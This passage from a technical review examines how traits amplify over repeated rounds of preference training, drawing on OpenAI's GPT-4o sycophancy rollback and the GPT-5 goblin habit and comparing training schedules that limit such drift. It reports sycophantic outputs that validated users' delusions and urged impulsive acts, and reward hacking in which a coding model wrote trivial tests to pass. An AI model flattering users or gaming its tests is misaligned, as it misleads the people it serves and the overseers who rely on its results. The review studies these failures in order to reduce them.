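This is the exact solution for RLHF at τ = 1 with a moving reference policy, so the earlier covariance formula applies to each round. It also means that t rounds of copying give the same result as one round of RLHF at τ = 1/t. Developers are therefore optimising a reward, more strongly with each generation, even if they believe they are only imitating good examples.

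The table shows how much difference selection makes to a trait that begins at 10%. The figures are calculated from the formulas and assume perfect imitation and unlimited data. In the third and fourth columns, people prefer the trait 55:45. In the last column, an automatic ranker favours the trait, however slightly, and the four outputs differ only in that trait.

| Rounds | No selection | People choose one of two | People choose one of very many | Ranker picks the best of four |
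|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 12.0% | 34% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.9% | 16.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 45% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 44% | 86% | 100% |

As with response length, a perfectly consistent ranker spreads the trait much faster than people with a weak preference. Other qualities also affect the ranking, so growth would be slower than the last column shows. Outputs shaped by a biased reward can also carry a habit into later training, as happened with mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

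Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the effect with a generator of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the user preferred any image that the classifier recognised with confidence. This preference was not designed to favour any class, but some classes are easier to recognise than others, and their shares drifted steadily apart. The reward was for confident recognition rather than class, just as the reward in *Alignment Tampering* was for a quality other than the planted keyword.

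Adding original data to each round limits the drift. If half of the training data always came from the original model, the trait in the fourth column would settle at about 12% instead of continuing to rise. In the experiment with confident images, training on two-thirds real photographs and one-third selected images kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still improved.

In these calculations, people's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes change as they see a model's outputs. If training relies entirely on outputs that users select, one option eventually dominates, and which one depends on initial advantage. If each round also includes enough reference data, the system settles at the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

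### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Pretraining data gathered since about 2023 contain a lot of text from ChatGPT and similar systems. According to one hypothesis, this makes recent base models sycophantic before they receive any RLHF. Preference training made early chatbots flatter their users, the flattery spread across the web, and new models pick it up when they learn what a chatbot sounds like. If so, comparing a recent model before and after RLHF would underestimate how much sycophancy RLHF causes, because some of the base model's sycophancy would also come from RLHF, through the text of earlier chatbots.

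The hypothesis that models learn sycophancy from chatbot text fits the finding that most of the sycophancy in some recent open models appeared before preference training. It also doesn't require amplification, since ordinary copying can pass a trait on at full strength. But chatbot text can't be the only source. In 2022, before ChatGPT's outputs had spread, Perez and colleagues found high levels of sycophancy in large models without RLHF. Models can also learn it from people flattering one another online.

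A direct test would be to train two models from scratch on the same data, except that the second model's corpus would have human-written conversations and advice in place of the chatbot text. The chatbot text would need to be replaced because deleting it would also reduce the total amount of dialogue the second model sees. If the hypothesis is right, the second model would be less sycophantic before preference training, and its sycophancy would rise more than the first model's if both then went through identical RLHF. Training a third model on a corpus whose chatbot conversations contain no flattery would show whether sycophancy comes from copying flattering examples or from learning to act as an assistant.

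## Two cases in deployed models: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI has published accounts of how ChatGPT developed two unwanted habits. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users, and between November 2025 and April 2026 several GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often. The company traced each habit partly to a reward. Only the goblin habit appeared in several successive models and could therefore show growth from round to round.

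### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

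OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, and Willison compared it to a good postmortem on a service outage. According to this account, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Lambert reproduces a conversation in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

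OpenAI had released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, its researchers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the result. The candidate changes for the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

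Changing the weights can have this effect even if the individual rewards stay the same. Suppose the primary reward has a gap of −0.10 for flattering answers, the reward from clicks has a gap of +0.20, and training uses a weighted average of the two. If clicks get a fifth of the weight, the combined gap is −0.04. If they get half, it is +0.05. With τ = 0.04, one exact optimisation would reduce flattery from 10% of answers to 4% in the first case and raise it to 28% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI published neither the weights nor the gaps.

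Similar arithmetic explains how each change could pass its own test. If the gap starts at −0.05 and each of three changes adds 0.02, any one of them leaves it negative, but all three together bring it to +0.01. Lambert's intuition is that the clicks had the stronger effect because reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to move.

OpenAI's explanation therefore describes a reweighting of rewards within one round of training, so the case is not evidence of growth over several rounds. Some sycophancy may have built up earlier. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while before the update, but it gives no measurements from previous versions. A loop could have formed if the update had stayed in place, because users who had grown used to flattery would have supplied the clicks for the next round of training. But OpenAI began the rollback only three days after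 the release was complete.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

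The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, so it relied on much the same user reactions as the new reward. If users like flattery, a more flattering model scores higher on both the test and the reward. The split-data test that Bai and colleagues used to detect overoptimisation has the same weakness.

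What people like can differ considerably from what helps them. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots' verbal habits and sycophancy, describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

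After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle updates. These measures mostly help catch a bias before release. The company also planned to change what the model learns by revising its training techniques and weighting long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

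### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

The goblin habit was mostly harmless, but it took OpenAI months to explain. After users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, the company looked into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. The article does not give the words' absolute frequencies.

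Mentions of creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, because a model told to be playful is likely to use more whimsical metaphors even without special training.

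OpenAI then checked whether its rewards favoured answers that mentioned the creatures. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, so researchers can compare the scores of answers with and without a trait. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to make this comparison for "goblin" and "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

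This audit measures the direction of the reward gap on the policy's own answers, which Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiments showed are the right ones to use. But OpenAI published neither the size of the gap nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the gap favouring the creatures in 16. If the datasets were independent and the gap equally likely to go either way, it would favour the creatures in at least 16 of 21 about 1% of the time. Chance becomes a somewhat better explanation if OpenAI examined many rewards and reported the most striking one.

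The audit also doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Researchers could test this by replacing each mention of a goblin with an ordinary noun and scoring the answers again. The habit would spread in much the same way whether the reward favoured the words or the playfulness that came with them, as with Hahm and colleagues' planted keyword.

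### How the habit reached other conditions

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without that prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond the prompt, the company tracked both kinds of answer during training. Mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with the Nerdy prompt and without it.

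The exact solution for an optimised policy does not cover this kind of spillover, which can happen because a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. If training raises the network's internal score for "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, and the word is rare, it becomes more common by about the same factor everywhere. For example, it might rise from 1% to 3% of answers under Nerdy and from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere. A habit can therefore spread to every condition and still be hard to notice in most of them.

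Between released models, however, the rise in goblin mentions varied widely across ChatGPT's personalities. According to PC Gamer's figures from OpenAI's chart, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly. (Published readings of the chart for the default personality range from a 64% rise to a slight fall.) These figures don't directly contradict the near-equal rise during training, because they compare two released models. They suggest that the habit spread more easily to personalities that resemble Nerdy.

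OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward, so another reward or a change in the training data could have contributed to the rise of goblins in ordinary answers.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of transfer under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt in every example, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. After training under a distinctive persona, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that persona and 0.4% under other prompts. Goblin mentions also stayed largely confined to the training prompt when that prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

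Two kinds of training made the goblin habit spread to other prompts. When Qwen3-4B learned the habit under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. After earlier training on goblins with no system prompt, training under a persona raised the rate under other prompts to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues think a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that a habit becomes general once training changes this default.

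By this account, the Nerdy reward alone might not have spread the habit of mentioning goblins very far. The habit would spread much more once examples with goblins entered general fine-tuning data, especially if those examples lacked the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not say which prompts accompanied them.

These experiments used imitation, whereas OpenAI first rewarded the style through reinforcement learning. In an experiment that did use reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues let a coding model earn full reward by writing its own trivial test instead of a correct solution. The model did this in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, which described it as an expert programmer, in 41.8% with no system prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. A rewarded behaviour can therefore spread well beyond its training prompt, even without reuse of the model's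 outputs.

### OpenAI's feedback loop

OpenAI proposes a five-step loop to explain why goblins kept appearing more often. In this loop, *rollouts* are the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. The evidence differs from step to step.

| Step | OpenAI's evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to do this | Known from the design |
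| 2. Some rewarded answers contain the tic | Creature words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | Measured |
| 3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| 4. Developers use rollouts for supervised fine-tuning | Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained "goblin" or "gremlin" | Words found, but no count and no proof of their origin |
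| 5. The model produces the tic more readily | Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5 | Rise measured, cause inferred |

The last two steps would make a habit learned in one round grow over several. The main evidence for them is that GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. The increase therefore can't have come from users selecting that personality.

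They could still have come from the Nerdy reward. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it understood the problem, and it does not say whether that training included the reward. If the training did include it, GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit the same way its predecessors did, and the fine-tuning examples could have added little. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could fine-tune two copies of a model without the reward, using data that is identical except that only one copy's data includes the creature examples.

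The case is consistent with growth from round to round, and OpenAI had access to the data that made this explanation plausible. But the case doesn't provide an estimate of the loop gain. The published percentages compare different pairs of models, and the rewards, training data and models may all have changed between releases. Even a steady rise might be the accumulated effect of applying the same reward to each new model.

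### Fixes that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions fell in GPT-5.4's answers. If Nerdy still accounted for two-thirds of the goblins, withdrawing it would remove most of them from ChatGPT without changing the model's parameters. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples that contained creature words.

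A single odd word is much easier to filter out than sycophancy, but deciding which words to filter still took some judgement. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

None of this could undo the training GPT-5.5 had already received. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in Willison (2026), that banned talk of goblins and several other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction only suppressed the habit, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

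About four months passed between the first count of goblins and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. If a developer starts training the next model during such a delay, that model can acquire the habit even if the developer later finds and removes the cause.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

In both cases, the habits developed unintentionally in a product that had 500 million weekly users by April 2025. Laboratory experiments can't reproduce those conditions. But OpenAI chose which figures to publish, and it has an interest in presenting its faults as understood and fixed. Outsiders can't inspect the rewards or the training data, so they can check the models' behaviour much more easily than OpenAI's explanation of it.

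There is some independent confirmation of the goblin case. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from April 2026, quotes a statement by the company behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Arena had plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its own traffic, and said the phenomenon was real. Its site ran the models without any instruction to suppress these words.

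*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports two failed attempts to provoke the habit directly. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. In ten answers about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The piece takes this as evidence against a cause in RLHF, but the tests could easily have missed the habit. If a word appears in 2% of answers, a sample of ten will contain none 82% of the time. Questions about creatures may also fail to trigger a habit of using them as metaphors.

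Other developers have published less about how such habits arise. Wu and colleagues reviewed eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest ones. They do describe a correction by the Chinese company Xiaomi, which released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and replaced it three days later with a version that repeated itself less. Xiaomi kept the same model name in its developer interface, so anyone who compared answers from before and after the replacement could have thought that a single model's behaviour had changed.

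Anthropic has measured sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 9% overall, but 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, according to results quoted by Willison. An average can therefore hide a strong habit in one area, much as ChatGPT's overall figures hid the concentration of goblins under the Nerdy personality. These rates don't show whether sycophancy rose or fell between versions.

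Hillebrandt claims in *WaClaude* that Claude overuses words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", and that Anthropic changed the system prompt to discourage them. Hillebrandt suspects that Anthropic's written constitution for Claude caused the habit, but the company has not confirmed a cause. An older example is "delve", one of the words that became more common in scientific writing after chatbots became popular. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 21 such words by Juzek and Ward, who considered preference training a plausible contributor but could not establish the mechanism.

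A case from Meta resembles the GPT-4o update more closely. In April 2025 the company promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena. Lambert explains that the ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for the site's voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released had a more reasonable tone and later ranked far lower. The difference shows how much optimising for quick public votes can change a model's manner, again without the need for repeated rounds.

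More reports may now appear while a habit is still developing. According to Pearl (2026, *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*), OpenAI introduced a framework in September 2026 for publishing cases of misbehaviour soon after it observes them, even if it has not fully explained or fixed them. Such reports could give outsiders a series of measurements from before and after a fix, and would be less likely to leave out cases that OpenAI never explained.

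## Which training schedules dampen the growth

OpenAI had already started training its next model when it traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward. Other developers are likely to be in the same position, so a training schedule that limits biases nobody has noticed yet would help. Several groups have compared schedules, mostly with small models and simulated labellers.

### A comparison over four rounds

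Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions with simulated human feedback. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of people, labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers fitted a smaller reward model to these labels, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. They then optimised the policy against this smaller model for 6,000 steps of PPO. They used eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

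Researchers tracked the scores that a small reward model and a large one gave the policy as it moved away from the original. The large model's score served as the true score. In the first round, it fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Over later rounds the two scores moved closer together, and the policy earned a higher true score at the same divergence. The gains flattened after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained under every schedule. The researchers also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores and found a mismatch that was partly hidden in the averages. This mismatch grew again at high divergence in all four rounds.

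The schedules differed in three ways, the first being which comparisons the reward model learned from. Keeping the comparisons from every round gave clearly higher true scores than using only the newest, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. A sample from all rounds, cut to the size of one round's data, did only slightly better than the newest data alone. By the fourth round, keeping everything meant training on about 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options used 1,000, so most of the advantage probably came from having more data, not from including older data. The old labels have already been collected, though, so keeping them only adds computing time for fitting the reward model.

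The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters to make a single model. At 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using only the newest reward model. At 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot, and by the fourth round they nearly matched the results from keeping all the data.

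The choice of starting policy mattered most for recovery from a bad round. Restarting from the original model every round was the most robust option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average true scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that used the same kind of data but restarted kept improving. Continued optimisation also made the policy's answers less varied, which leaves PPO fewer alternatives to reinforce.

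Interpolation is a compromise between the two. Each round starts part of the way from the previous round's starting point to its result:

start_k = (1 − η) · start_(k−1) + η · result_(k−1)

Interpolation averages the parameters of the two models, and η sets how much of the last round's learning to keep. Interpolated policies improved steadily, more so with the larger reward model, but they did not match restarted ones within four rounds. Interpolation also failed to recover the runs that had overoptimised most badly. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might outperform restarting over more rounds, because a policy that restarts every time can only improve as much as one round allows.

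In these runs, each round's starting policy was also the reference policy for the KL penalty, so the two changed together. But the penalty's coefficient τ was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 would lower the reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty therefore can't have had much effect, and the failure to recover must come mainly from the parameters each round started with.

Wolf and colleagues did not follow any particular trait, so the best direct evidence that restarting limits a trait is still Roe and colleagues' DPO experiment, where restarting stopped most of the growth. A more basic limitation of Wolf and colleagues' experiment is that the same 7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and judged the results, so any bias it had counted as quality. The experiment measures how well repeated rounds repair the small reward model's errors, but it would have missed a bias in the labels.

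### The planted keyword over five rounds

Hahm and colleagues tested the best schedule from that comparison on their planted keyword, "AI". After each round they chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate, sampled four answers from it to each of 2,560 new prompts, and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added the resulting pairs to all the earlier ones, fitted a new reward model and restarted the policy from the initial model, which used the keyword in 19% of its answers.

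The table shows how the comparisons changed. The figures for new pairs follow from the published totals.

| Round | Pairs so far | Only the preferred answer has the keyword | Both answers have it | New pairs where only the preferred answer has it | New pairs where both have it | Keyword use during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 41.2% | 3.1% | Rises to nearly 100% |
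| 2 | 7,680 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 3.1% | 96.9% | Rises to nearly 100% |
| 3 | 10,240 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 4.4% | 95.6% | Rises to nearly 100% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 1.7% | 98.3% | Rises more slowly |
| 5 | 15,360 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 9.7% | 90.1% | Largely suppressed |

Two rounds of fresh labels made almost no difference. After the first round nearly every answer contained the keyword, so few new pairs could shift its reward gap. New comparisons stopped favouring the keyword but did not penalise it. Only about six pairs in the whole collection had the keyword only in the rejected answer, the same number in round five as in round one.

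The keyword eventually lost influence even though no labels counted against it. In the first batch, the keyword and good answers went together, so a reward model could predict the labels from either the keyword or the quality of the answer. When both answers have the keyword, the reward model has to learn what else makes an answer better. What it learns also predicts the labels in the first batch, so it relies less on the keyword.

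This can't be the full explanation, because the policy's win rate also rose more slowly in round five. Hahm and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between bias and quality. Most of the later comparisons were between two fairly good answers, whereas a restarted policy still writes many harmful ones. The reward model may have become worse at distinguishing good answers from harmful ones, and so had less effect on the policy in any direction. Using the round-five reward model to score matched answers with and without the keyword would help separate the two explanations.

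It's also unclear whether the suppression would have lasted. If the round-five policy seldom used the keyword, some pairs of its answers would again have the keyword in only one answer. That answer would usually be the better one, so the next batch of labels could restart the process.

This is probably close to the slowest correction to expect for a trait that labellers don't want, because the initial model wrote hardly any good answers without the keyword. If it had written more, labellers could have preferred them in round two, which would have given the reward model direct evidence against the keyword.

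### Reward models built to resist bias

A better reward model might remove the need for so many rounds. Hahm and colleagues tested three such designs in a single round. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can use, which should make it drop details that don't help predict preferences. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models trained from the same starting model with different settings. RRM adds artificial pairs in which a poor answer to the prompt beats a good answer to a different prompt, because the good answer is off-topic.

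The artificial pairs included many rejected answers with the keyword. In the augmented data, the keyword appeared only in the rejected answer in 4.1% of pairs, up from 0.1%, and only in the preferred answer in 10.3%. When only one answer had the keyword, that answer was still preferred about 70% of the time, which may be why RRM limited the keyword's spread under PPO without stopping it. InfoRM also limited the spread, but with WARM the keyword reached every answer.

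Averaging reward models removes errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. WARM's members were all trained on the same labels, so they had learned to favour the same keyword. When two answers had matching content, WARM scored the one with the keyword higher 96.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary reward model. The reward models that Wolf and colleagues combined were trained on different rounds, so their errors are more likely to differ, but combining them would not remove a preference that the labellers hold in every round.

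InfoRM favoured the keyword in 87.0% of matched pairs, more often than the ordinary reward model did, but the keyword spread less with InfoRM under PPO. None of the three designs reduced the keyword's spread under best-of-N, where it was about the same for all three.

### Errors fade and tastes accumulate

Retraining helped steadily in one of these experiments but did not help until the fourth round in the other. In the earlier calculation with a moving reference policy, a trait grew in every round. These results are compatible if we distinguish a mistake in the reward model from a preference that the labellers hold.

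Suppose a trait starts at 10% and τ is 0.4. In one case, an error makes the first reward model overrate the trait by 0.80, and fresh labels remove the error completely from the second round on. In the other, labellers have the 55:45 preference from the earlier example in every round. The table uses the earlier closed form, so it assumes exact optimisation.

| Round | Error, original reference policy | Error, moving reference policy | Taste, original reference policy | Taste, moving reference policy |
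|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 15.5% | 23% |
| 3 | 10% | 45% | 15.5% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 45% | 15.5% | 45% |

Fresh labels remove the error from the reward model in the first two cases, but they remove the trait from the policy only if the policy goes back to the original reference. Otherwise nothing pushes the policy back from 45%, because the new reward neither favours nor penalises the trait. This may partly explain why Wolf and colleagues' continued runs did not recover. To bring the trait down, the labels would have to penalise it. People may penalise padding or heavy flattery, but they are less likely to penalise a harmless word.

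Fresh labels don't weaken a bias, and keeping the original reference policy only stops it from building up. To get below the first round's 15.5%, a developer has to change the reward, for instance by penalising the trait, or change the labellers and their instructions.

The planted keyword at first behaved more like a taste, because the policy had so few good answers without it.

### The reference policy

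The table makes a fixed reference policy look like the obvious choice. Measurements of overall quality don't all agree.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three rounds of DPO and swapped 10% of the labels at random. When each round used the latest policy as its reference, performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They then built each round's reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights. The final model beat the starting model's answers 68.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when they let the weights collapse onto a single policy and 64.8% when the weights were almost equal.

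Random label swaps have no consistent direction, so this tests the method against noise but not against a preference the labellers share. The method might do less well against a shared preference, because it chooses the weights that make the averaged model agree best with the labels. Policies that had already learned that preference would tend to get more weight.

The case for a moving reference is that a good policy may need to end up far from where it began. According to *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), a fixed reference makes that harder as DPO training goes on. The paper proposes either copying the current policy into the reference at intervals or blending it in gradually. But a reference that moves freely can fail. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) updated the reference of an image generator every 32 training steps. Once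 the reference had lost the ability to make good images, it no longer restrained the model in training, which degenerated too. The paper proposes limiting how far the reference may move from the initial model. It also suggests keeping the initial model as a second reference with its own penalty.

The exact solution shows what a second reference would do to a bias. Let a be the share of the penalty that applies to the original model π_0, with the rest applying to the latest policy. The best policy in round n is then

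π_n ∝ π_0^a · π_(n−1)^(1−a) · exp(r/τ)

When a share a of the KL penalty is measured against the original reference, each round keeps only a fraction 1 − a of the accumulated effect of earlier rounds. If the reward doesn't change, the process settles where a single round with the original reference and a KL coefficient of aτ would have ended. In the 55:45 example, an even split (a = 0.5) raises the trait from 10% to 15.5%, 19% and 21% over three rounds, and it settles at 23%. Even a small share limits the growth, but the limit can be very high. With a = 0.1, the trait would eventually reach 94%.

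### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Collecting labels every round is expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get some of the benefit from the labels that developers already have. They periodically refit the reward model with more weight on the pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce, so that it becomes more accurate on those. A pair's weight is

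w = [π_new(y⁺ | x) · π_new(y⁻ | x)] / [π_old(y⁺ | x) · π_old(y⁻ | x)]

After three stages of this training, a 1-billion-parameter policy summarising Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. An 8-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of people. Both figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.7 points respectively.

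The weighting may explain only part of the improvement, because the method also moves the reference policy at each stage. In a separate comparison with one seed, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with a moving reference 67.5% and the full method 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model, and the remaining 4 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds. The weights also had very little effect on how much each pair counted, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to limit their variation. A pair a million times as likely under the new policy counted at most about 1.4% more.

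A weaker penalty did not explain the benefit of moving the reference either. The researchers tried several values of τ with the original reference, and none did as well as the full method. In later work on the same task, Ackermann and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that the reference should change only some time after the reward stops rising, because by then the policy has settled in a region where small changes to it hardly affect the reward. They link such flat regions to less reward hacking.

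A moving reference can thus improve the policy when the problem is reward model error, but still let a preference that the labellers share build up. These experiments could not have detected that build-up, because the same model supplied the labels and judged the summaries. When GPT-4.1 nano did both jobs, the full method again scored higher than PPO, at 70.4% against 57.0%.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO without new labels, and reports faster training and higher true reward. Gauthier and colleagues' foresighted policy optimisation addresses the same weakness by changing the reward the policy receives. None of these methods adds information about what people want, so they can't remove a preference already in the labels.

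### How long to optimise between labels

Shorter rounds limit how much a reward model error can amplify a trait before labellers see the results. If the error of 0.80 in the earlier example lasted for half as much optimisation, the trait would reach 23% instead of 45%. Shorter rounds make no difference for a taste with a moving reference policy, because eight half-length rounds apply the same total pressure as four full ones.

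*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a schedule much like the best one in Wolf and colleagues' comparison. Each round collects new answers from the latest policy, keeps all earlier comparisons, and restarts both models. Shorter rounds improve performance more, but they mean training new models more often, and the extra computing soon becomes a burden. The paper's own method avoids this by updating both models continuously as labels arrive. This takes less computing, but the models are never restarted, and a policy that never restarts may keep a habit after the reward model has stopped rewarding it.

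Very short rounds also have a practical drawback. In the 2025 summarisation experiments, refitting the reward model after every 100,000 training samples worked better than refitting after 50,000 or 25,000. PPO relies on a second network that predicts future reward, and the researchers reset this network at every stage. They suspect that its poor early predictions spoiled the shorter stages. But they collected no labels between stages, so the result is weak evidence about how often to ask labellers.

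In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy that had learned to begin many of its replies with "Okay" exploited the same patterns in longer conversations as before. The policy talked to a simulated patient for up to four replies, and the reward model scored each one with the conversation so far in view. This setup could in principle expose a habit within a single round, because the reward model sees the policy's earlier replies. Penalties aimed at the exploited patterns did help, both with single replies and with whole conversations.

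### Replaying and filtering data

When a model's own outputs supply the next round's data, developers can mix in older comparisons. Chen and colleagues tested this with DICE, their self-ranking method. In two rounds of 9,600 pairs each, they varied the share of pairs that came from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the model's original preference training. An even mixture worked best for Zephyr. (GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so this was not a test of replaying human judgements.)

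Using only old pairs was much worse. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 13.4% after one round, then fell to 4.6% after the second, although a Llama 3 model improved slightly under the same treatment. Using only new pairs risks reinforcing preferences the model already has.

Replay alone did not limit answer length. After one round without a length correction, Zephyr's answers averaged 2,570 characters with new pairs only and 2,600 with the even mixture, though replay raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 15.9%. With the correction, replay shortened answers from 2,109 characters to 1,848 and hardly changed the win rate. General-purpose replay therefore seems to protect quality, but a particular bias still needs its own correction.

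DICE stopped improving after three rounds, much like Wolf and colleagues' policies. Replay also has a limited role in the theory of repeated retraining, because old data don't change where the process settles. Khorsandi and colleagues add that each round takes time and memory in proportion to the number of datasets kept.

Filtering acts on the reused outputs. DICE selected pairs to balance their length, which made answers shorter, and this is the closest thing to a controlled test of filtering. Length and mentions of goblins are easy to count, but sycophancy is harder to count, and removing the comparisons that seemed to cause it hardly reduced it. Filtering also requires someone to have noticed the trait, whereas restarts and a fixed reference policy limit even habits that nobody has noticed.

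### The levers compared

The table shows how each measure could affect a growing bias. "Error" means a mistake in the reward model, and "taste" means a preference that labellers share.

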